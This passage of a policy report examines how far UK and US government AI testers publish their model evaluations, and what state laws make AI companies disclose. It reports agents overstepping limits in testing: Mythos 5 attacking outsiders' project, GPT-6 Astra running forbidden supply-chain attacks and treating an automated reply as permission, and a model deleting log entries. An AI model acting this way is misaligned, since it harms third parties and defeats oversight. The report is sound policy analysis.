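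The institute openly reported its other mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI had not set up monitoring for the test itself and noticed only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

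AISI published a week after the discovery. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives the date as 4 August. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and contacted others affected. There was also a technical report, 35 pages long according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI's long account of its own errors makes it hard to believe that this was a stunt to show off the power of the companies' new tools, as Out-Law reported some commentators suspected.

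It is less clear how much credit AISI deserves for choosing to disclose. GitHub, the maintainer and at least one member of the public who had examined the code knew about the activity, so silence would have been risky. Still, AISI could have issued a few vague paragraphs. Instead it gave figures that embarrassed both itself and a company it depends on for access.

The post reasonably does not name the open-source project or the people the agents approached. Readers had to take AISI's classification of the 19 actions largely on trust. AISI planned an independent review by METR but had not yet settled its scope. In October, AISI published two follow-ups, one on changes to its security and one on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

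### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

AISI then deliberately tested for the same behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This time it used an isolated environment with no internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The other websites and people the model encountered were simulated. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results AISI published on 28 September. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. As in the system card's figures, stricter instructions made the attacks rare but did not eliminate them.

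Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply instructing it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Reporting only a percentage would have hidden this behaviour, which could mean that Astra is more inclined to consult people than the older models were, or that it is better at finding an excuse.

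Some of this was already public. OpenAI had summarized AISI's tests in Astra's system card on 3 September, and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* drew attention to the attacks soon afterwards. AISI's own report, published on 28 September, compared Astra's attack rate with those of the older models. In this scenario, Astra was between four and five times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an attack, a large exception to OpenAI's claim that Astra was the better behaved of the two overall.

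The card's figures are hard to reconcile with the later report's. The card gives a 12 per cent rate of attempted attacks on forbidden targets in one version of AISI's test, while the later report gives 29.2 per cent for completed attacks. Completed attacks should be rarer than attempted ones, so the higher figure probably comes from a different set-up. Help Net Security's account gives percentages but not the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how much chance affected the results, and an outsider could not repeat the experiment.

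AISI's main caveat was again that Astra may have suspected it was in a simulation, and AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside one.

### How much of the testing becomes public

The government has said how many models AISI has tested, but not how many tests it has run. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, before and after release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He gave the same figure in another answer in April 2026, although AISI had tested new models in between, so 30 is best treated as a minimum.

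One way to estimate the published share is to count the company models named as the subject of an evaluation in the title or summary of an AISI blog post.

| Date of the minister's figure | Models tested | Models named as the subject of a report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 30 | 2 (the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) | Under 7 per cent |
| April 2026 | More than 30 | 6 (also Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview) | Under 20 per cent |

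This count is strict. AISI's charts in the Mythos Preview report include a dozen named models for comparison, among them GPT-4o and GPT-5. Including these, at least 15 models had some published result by the end of April 2026, possibly as many as half of those tested. AISI's research papers and the companies' system cards would add more.

But a single published score is a small part of an evaluation that may have covered hacking, biology, safeguards and behaviour. So AISI has probably published well under half of all its results, and no public source allows a better estimate.

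The published results are also not a random sample. In 2026, AISI's reports on named models have mostly covered hacking and misbehaviour. As of late October, its blog has no post presenting a named general-purpose model's results in biology or chemistry, where publication could help an attacker more directly. The closed models it has singled out all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, yet no title or summary on the blog mentions a Gemini model.

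Choosing which results to publish carries a risk of selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and withholding others in a way that misleads readers about the whole. There is no evidence that AISI has done this deliberately. But when AISI has published nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether it found nothing worrying, found something too dangerous to discuss, ran out of time, met an objection from the company or never had access.

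### Consent and goodwill

There is a good case that AISI serves the public better than its loose rules suggest. The 2026 reports contain results that Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have chosen to publicize, and neither company has publicly withdrawn AISI's access. AISI has also shared more of its methods than its 2024 policy implied. It has released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and a tool for studying transcripts, so other testers can use the same software even if they can't see its private questions.

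AISI is also more independent when it tests open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without permission. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other researchers can download both models and check AISI's work.

For closed models, AISI needs the companies to keep cooperating. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI has early access because developers respect it, in an exchange on Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That respect may well come from AISI's technical skill, but companies might also respect its discretion. The record so far doesn't show which matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long system cards that include some unflattering results, so a critical report from AISI does them relatively little harm. AISI has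 not yet issued a damaging report on a company that publishes much less about its own models, which would be a harder test.

Ministers can also influence AISI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at a conference in Munich in February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI has kept publishing on other subjects since then. But a minister who can change the institute's name and emphasis in a speech could probably make it publish less just as easily.

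Parliament ought to be able to object if that happened, but AISI has not always been easy to question. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. Its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director on 7 September that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months, and had then offered a date during a recess, when members were unavailable. AISI was dealing with the aftermath of its July incident for part of that time, and it did not refuse to meet. Still, a committee that waits two months for a meeting will struggle to ask why a particular result has not been published. The American testing center, AISI's partner in the joint reports of 2024, had similarly informal arrangements and has since stopped publishing its research.

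## Why did the United States stop publishing its model evaluations, and can the records be obtained?

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The administration has defended secrecy in general terms, but it does not seem to have publicly explained this order. CAISI had published few of its results before then, and its known reports on particular models under the second Trump administration were all about Chinese models.

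### Four reports from more than 40 evaluations

NIST wrote in its 5 May announcement that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations. It did not say that CAISI had published them, though press descriptions of the centre as a body that tests models and informs the public could easily give that impression. On 4 June, only four of the centre's news posts listed on NIST's website reported tests of particular models.

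| Published | Models tested | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (jointly with AISI) | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (jointly with AISI) | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |

Two of the reports therefore concern American models and two concern Chinese ones. CAISI may have published other results in posts about testing methods, so four is a minimum. Four is less than a tenth of the evaluations CAISI had completed, and the published share may be smaller. NIST's figure of more than 40 described CAISI's work under agreements with AI developers, and DeepSeek is not known to have such an agreement. If the figure leaves out the DeepSeek tests, CAISI had published only two of those evaluations, or under 5 per cent.

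Both American reports date from the Biden administration, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The summaries of its later posts name only DeepSeek's models as the subject of a test. CAISI also published other work in that period, including a paper on the statistics of model testing and another on how to monitor AI systems after release. These help other testers but do not show a customer how a particular model behaves.

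CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and published its report on 1 May. In a letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) cites the report as an example of CAISI's work comparing leading Chinese models with American ones. He also credits the centre's earlier DeepSeek report with exposing security weaknesses, so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

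CAISI, an American agency, published unfavourable findings about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, while most of its results on American models stayed private. This creates a risk of selective disclosure, because a reader would learn much more about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about those of its American rivals. But it doesn't prove that CAISI meant to favour American companies. CAISI depends on those companies for unreleased models and presumably had to protect their secrets, whereas it owed DeepSeek no confidentiality. The comparisons with DeepSeek may also include some scores for American models.

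### The May agreements

CAISI's leadership was already unstable when the center signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after only days in charge. The Journal reported that some officials blamed the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Chris Fall was director by 5 May, when NIST announced the agreements.

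NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. It did not mention publishing results. The agreements extended the government's access to unreleased models but, as far as NIST's description shows, gave the public no right to see the findings.

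The announcement was removed from the government website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that visitors on 11 May found an error message in its place, and that the link later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the change, and Reuters did not report that any of the companies had withdrawn from the agreements.

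According to the Journal's sources, White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI. They may have wanted to avoid advertising arrangements that the order could change. A need to protect dangerous information is a less convincing explanation, because the announcement contained no test results, attack methods or software flaws. The removal fits better with a dispute inside the government over who should deal with AI companies, which later reporting on the halt also describes.

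### What the June order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep America ahead in AI.

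The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and does not name CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. Even that role was added late, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the signed order with a draft from May.

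Trump gave the agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, developers could have the government assess their models, give it early access to them, and work with it to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would also receive a model early.

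Under the order, developers can give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* instead describes access up to 30 days before a model's "wider release". If a company planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, 61 days before the public. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued over the framework, calls the 30 days "exclusive access", but that phrase is not in the order.

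BGR reported that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The technology news site TNW described the change as a move from a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day one. BGR's summary includes the shorter period but not a change from mandatory to voluntary, so the signed text is a safer source for what companies must do.

Under that text, a developer can decline to take part. The order also bars the use of this part to create a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Trump did require the agencies to build both the classified process and the framework. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the reviews and urging Congress to make such protections mandatory.

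The order does not forbid CAISI from publishing or require anyone else to publish. It allows the agencies to share their cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In his letter, Budd interpreted this as letting the NSA's director decide when to share. The order clearly lets the director decide which models are covered, but it does not clearly give the director control over sharing. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI's work includes biological and chemical risks.

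### The instruction to stop

The Journal reported the halt on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Its unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue to test models and share its work with other agencies. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* confirmed on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

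The White House reported that it had finished the framework by the 60-day deadline of 1 August, but the public reports had not resumed three months later. If officials only wanted a pause while they set up the new system, it should have been short. They could argue that implementation continues for as long as agencies run the classified process, but then the pause would have no obvious end.

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together. She neither denied the instruction nor gave a reason for it. The administration defended secrecy more directly when it faced criticism over the framework. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House argued that parts of the evaluation process needed to stay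 secret and that security tests could contain classified information.

That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details of an attack, but a complete halt is harder to justify because it also stops summaries that leave out dangerous details and reports on models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. CAISI could have kept publishing both while the NSA set up its classified cyber tests.

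A struggle over who should be responsible for model testing explains more of what happened. The Journal's sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing. Other officials were angry because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Cairncross may still have sincerely believed both that the results were sensitive and that his office should control them, so none of this shows that security concerns were a pretext.

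OpenAI sided with CAISI, calling in early June for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. It also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with leading companies. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester, because security officials might delay the release of models they considered risky, according to analysts who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI's reported requests were about the centre's money and authority, so they do not show that it wanted CAISI to publish results about its models.

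Others in the administration worried about testing itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous process could hold back new products whichever agency ran it. His warning supports lighter testing, but it gives the government little reason to hide the results of tests it has already done.

### The framework and who saw it

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, quotes this remark from an Axios report.

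Some companies had seen much more. The cyber director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider). A person familiar with the discussions told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended a briefing on it. So the companies under review could comment on the rules, but their smaller competitors could not. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

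Fortune also repeated reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. If those reports are correct, the framework doesn't cover open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and gives CAISI no clear reason to stop publishing reports on them.

Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Protect Democracy points to a directive that a Commerce Department bureau issued to Anthropic under export-control law on 12 June. Within ninety minutes, the company had to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

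The directive relied on a different legal power from the June order. A developer could decline to join the framework without violating that order. But after seeing how quickly the government shut off Anthropic's models, it might reasonably fear the consequences of refusing. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

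Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether it lets a participating company release a model whenever it likes or commits it to waiting until officials are satisfied. They also cannot tell whether a company may publish the government's findings or must keep them confidential.

### A new name and a new reporting line

The centre's latest name reflects Trump's term for artificial intelligence. He began calling it "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By 30 September NIST had retitled one of its older web pages *Super intelligence* (2017), and by 8 November CAISI had added the phrase to its name, becoming CAISSI.

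The renaming itself did not change what the centre could publish, but control over AI policy was also moving towards the White House. On 4 October, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord there, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials in charge of the force, which would report directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

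On 8 November, AP reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who knew about the discussions. AP did not identify the office or describe what informal reporting would involve. It could mean giving regular updates or asking permission before reaching a conclusion. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be no public document that settles this.

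The centre was poorly placed to resist pressure. The director who replaced the former Anthropic researcher had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics told AP that the White House might change or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought working more closely with Trump's staff could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. AP reported no case of the White House altering a result.

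Publication would provide some protection against that kind of interference. If CAISSI reported its scores and methods, outside experts could question a conclusion that didn't match the evidence. While its results remain private, a director who softens a finding under pressure has little reason to fear that anyone outside government will notice. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

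The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up the new force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

### Requests from Congress

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, asking them to keep CAISI's testing going and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd belongs to Trump's party and supported giving the NSA a larger part in testing, and he wanted it to work with CAISI.

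Budd's argument for publication was mostly about competition with China. He praised the DeepSeek reports and wrote that public findings help American researchers and companies build better models. That reasoning applies less clearly to a damaging report on an American model, because publishing it would inform customers and researchers but might also help a foreign competitor. Budd did not say which results should remain private.

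Senator Budd's office announced his request on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials could legally ignore a letter from one senator, but a committee with subpoena power would be harder to refuse.

AP reported that Congress started asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, but did not say who asked or whether they received an answer. TechRadar reported that in September, as pressure over the framework grew, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of failing to protect people from the dangers of AI.

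Legislators also had a practical reason to want the framework's terms. In July the administration had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share such information, but that protection was due to expire on 30 September. Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew it without knowing the programme's terms or which companies had joined.

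### The freedom-of-information suit

The main attempt to get documents came from outside Congress. On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The Act gives the public a right to request federal records, with nine exemptions.

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for six kinds of record, none of them test results. Three concerned the framework, covering its text, its legal basis, and the companies taking part in it or considered for it. The other three concerned GOLD EAGLE, covering its legal basis, the companies involved, and the terms on which companies joined. In its complaint, Protect Democracy stressed that it was not asking for classified information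 or for the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, the public might learn who can see a model early and what a company promises when it joins, but would not learn whether any American model had failed a test. NIST is not among the four agencies in the suit, so the case does not directly cover CAISI's files.

Protect Democracy argued that secret rules make ordinary oversight impossible, because Congress cannot question terms it has not seen and a company that the government has excluded cannot find out why. Independent testers also cannot tell whether the government checks for the kind of behaviour seen when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Allen (2026) added in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration had a history of using regulation to pressure companies. He was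 arguing for the plaintiff, and the available records do not show whether favouritism affected the AI reviews.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to treat its request as urgent because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not respond within the ten days the law allows for a decision on urgent treatment. The White House science office asked the group to submit its request another way.

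Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order faster processing, and its complaint sought the records by 30 September. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the legal basis for both programmes, the terms that companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, and documents identifying trusted partners.

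The government replied on 30 October, refusing to release any part of the 30 records (60 pages) that the agencies had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying list of documents, which Protect Democracy posted online. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

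| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The list is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case. It describes each document and the reason for withholding it, so the other side can challenge the decision without seeing the contents. According to this index, the government was already telling companies on 25 June which partners could have early access, more than a month before the date on the finished framework. That supports Protect Democracy's claim that officials were vetting access to new models by late June.

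The index also lists no document described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may have found no such document, or they may have defined the category narrowly. They cited only the draft order from May on the legal basis for both programmes. That draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about who had authority to do what. It may contain a legal justification that the public has not seen, but its listing does not show that the justification is sound.

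### What the exemptions protect

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security reasons. In an unrelated case summarized by the Justice Department, an agency defended its use of this exemption by arguing that officials had correctly classified the material under an executive order. In the Protect Democracy case, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

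This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have applied to only some of its contents. Trump's order required a classified benchmarking process but did not describe the framework as classified. The government claims that it cannot separate any releasable material from the seven pages. That looks weak for a document that presumably includes ordinary rules about who applies and when. If the pages contain a few secret thresholds, the government could black them out and release the rest.

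Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows an agency to withhold. The government relies here on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That protection might cover a customer list that a company submitted for security purposes. The argument seems harder to make for the framework, which the government wrote.

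The government uses exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, only for the messages about trusted partners. It said it drew up the partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Disclosure could harm a developer by showing competitors who its most important customers are. But the public also has an interest in the names, because early access to a powerful model could give one bank or software company an advantage over another. The government could reduce this conflict by publishing its criteria for choosing partners but not the partners' names.

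Exemption 5 protects certain communications within and between agencies so that officials can discuss options candidly before they decide. It also covers legal advice and some communications with the president. The draft order seems to fit the exemption, since it dates from before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion with government lawyers. The finished framework fits less clearly, because officials had already completed it and, according to Protect Democracy, shared it with selected AI companies, which makes it look less like internal advice.

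A judge does not have to accept these explanations. In an unrelated case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that courts review an agency's refusal afresh, interpret the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify its decision. National security claims can still be hard to defeat, because the plaintiff has to argue about documents it has not read. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none appears to have been reported by 4 December.

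Protect Democracy has already lost much of what it wanted because of the delay. It sought the records by the end of September, while Congress was considering the law behind GOLD EAGLE and companies were preparing new models. By the time the government refused, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A victory in 2027 would help people understand how the system had worked, but it would come too late to influence the releases that prompted the request.

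Anyone who wants the results of CAISI's 40 evaluations would need to make a separate request to NIST, and would probably face several of the same exemptions. Companies could object that reports on unreleased models contain trade secrets. The June order also lets the government promise confidentiality when it receives a model. In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block considers this important for developers worried about public disclosure requests. A request for a list of the models tested, with dates and subjects, might have a better chance than a request for full reports.

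The instruction that stopped publication would also be worth requesting, if officials put it in writing. It could show who made the decision, why, and whether they meant it to be temporary, without revealing how any model performed. The government might claim exemption 5 for it as an internal communication, but that claim would be weaker than for the advice that preceded it, because an instruction that CAISI had to follow is a decision.

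## What must companies disclose by law or agreement, and to whom?

AI companies must disclose some information regardless of what CAISI publishes. California's disclosure law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The European Union has had rules for the most capable models since August 2025. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump under which outside auditors would report to the companies' own boards.

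New York and Illinois based their laws on California's, so the three share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so a company could hardly avoid these laws by leaving those states.

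Which tests the laws cover depends on their definition of "catastrophic risk". They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human supervision to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. Read literally, this definition excludes a hack in which a criminal directs the model through every step. Tests for bias or bad medical advice usually fall outside it too.

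### What California makes companies publish

The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), predicted that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) would probably be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. The act requires two public documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

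One is a frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses third-party evaluators, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. But the developer writes the framework itself, and no official has to approve it.

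The other is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report, so the law mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing. California's legislators acknowledged this, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

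A summary can be very short, because SB 53 does not require a company to publish transcripts, the number of runs or the exact score that would have crossed a threshold. The one-sentence disclosure in the water-pump example might still be a legal problem, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. If a company claims stronger safeguards but omits that a disguised request got past them in 9 of 40 attempts, a court could consider this misleading. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

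The duty to publish depends on deployment, which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that gives a model to a few selected partners for ordinary work has deployed it and must publish a transparency report, even though the public cannot use the model. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, and neither does using it inside the company.

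A developer may redact either document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state does not routinely receive that text, so for a model on the market, California's officials ordinarily see the same test results as the public unless the attorney general investigates and demands more.

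### What California's officials receive in confidence

SB 53 also requires a large developer to give the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

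A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

This duty covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may fall outside all of these categories if it injures nobody and does limited damage.

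It would be hard to say whether the company had to report the deleted log entries in the water-pump example. The testers were measuring hacking skill and had not designed the test to provoke deceit, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the company could argue that the model had tampered with the target's logs rather than the company's own monitoring. The company would make that judgement itself, at least at first, and if it decided not to report the episode, the state might never learn of it.

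The California Public Records Act normally lets people request records from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, the summaries about internal use, and employees' reports of wrongdoing. The exemption covers even an incident report that contains no trade secrets or dangerous details. Because California's constitution protects access to official records, the Legislature had to justify the limit. It found that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weaker one for exempting every report in full, since the same law lets companies redact sensitive passages from their public documents.

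The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. The provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use, so legislators may find it harder to see those. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report containing only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. That report could show that incidents were becoming more common, but a customer couldn't use it to find out which company's model was involved.

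SB 53 also prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or outside researchers. It therefore does more to help information reach officials than to help it reach the public.

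Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the transparency rules. A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest the law treats as large. The law does not require an independent audit, so the attorney general would probably need an employee, a journalist or a rival to point out that something was missing.

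SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that had agreed to keep federal test results confidential might use this clause to resist publishing them in California. Outsiders cannot check whether the federal government's voluntary framework creates such a conflict, because its text is secret.

### New York's changes

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the first version with one close to California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires companies to publish the same two documents as in California and allows redactions on the same grounds.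 Its requirements for the framework are slightly stricter, since companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

The confidential reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days. The developer also needs the office's agreement to submit its summaries about internal use less often than every three months, while in California it can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing.

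New York's office may share the incident reports and the summaries about internal use with other government bodies. This lets more officials learn about a risk, but the public gains no additional access because the shared material remains exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

The exemption for the internal-use summaries seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to reports under section 1421, which deals with public documents, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California put its version of the duty in the same section as the public documents, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty and forgotten to update the reference. A court might well follow the obvious intention, particularly since another provision has companies submit these summaries confidentially. Still, someone who requested a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

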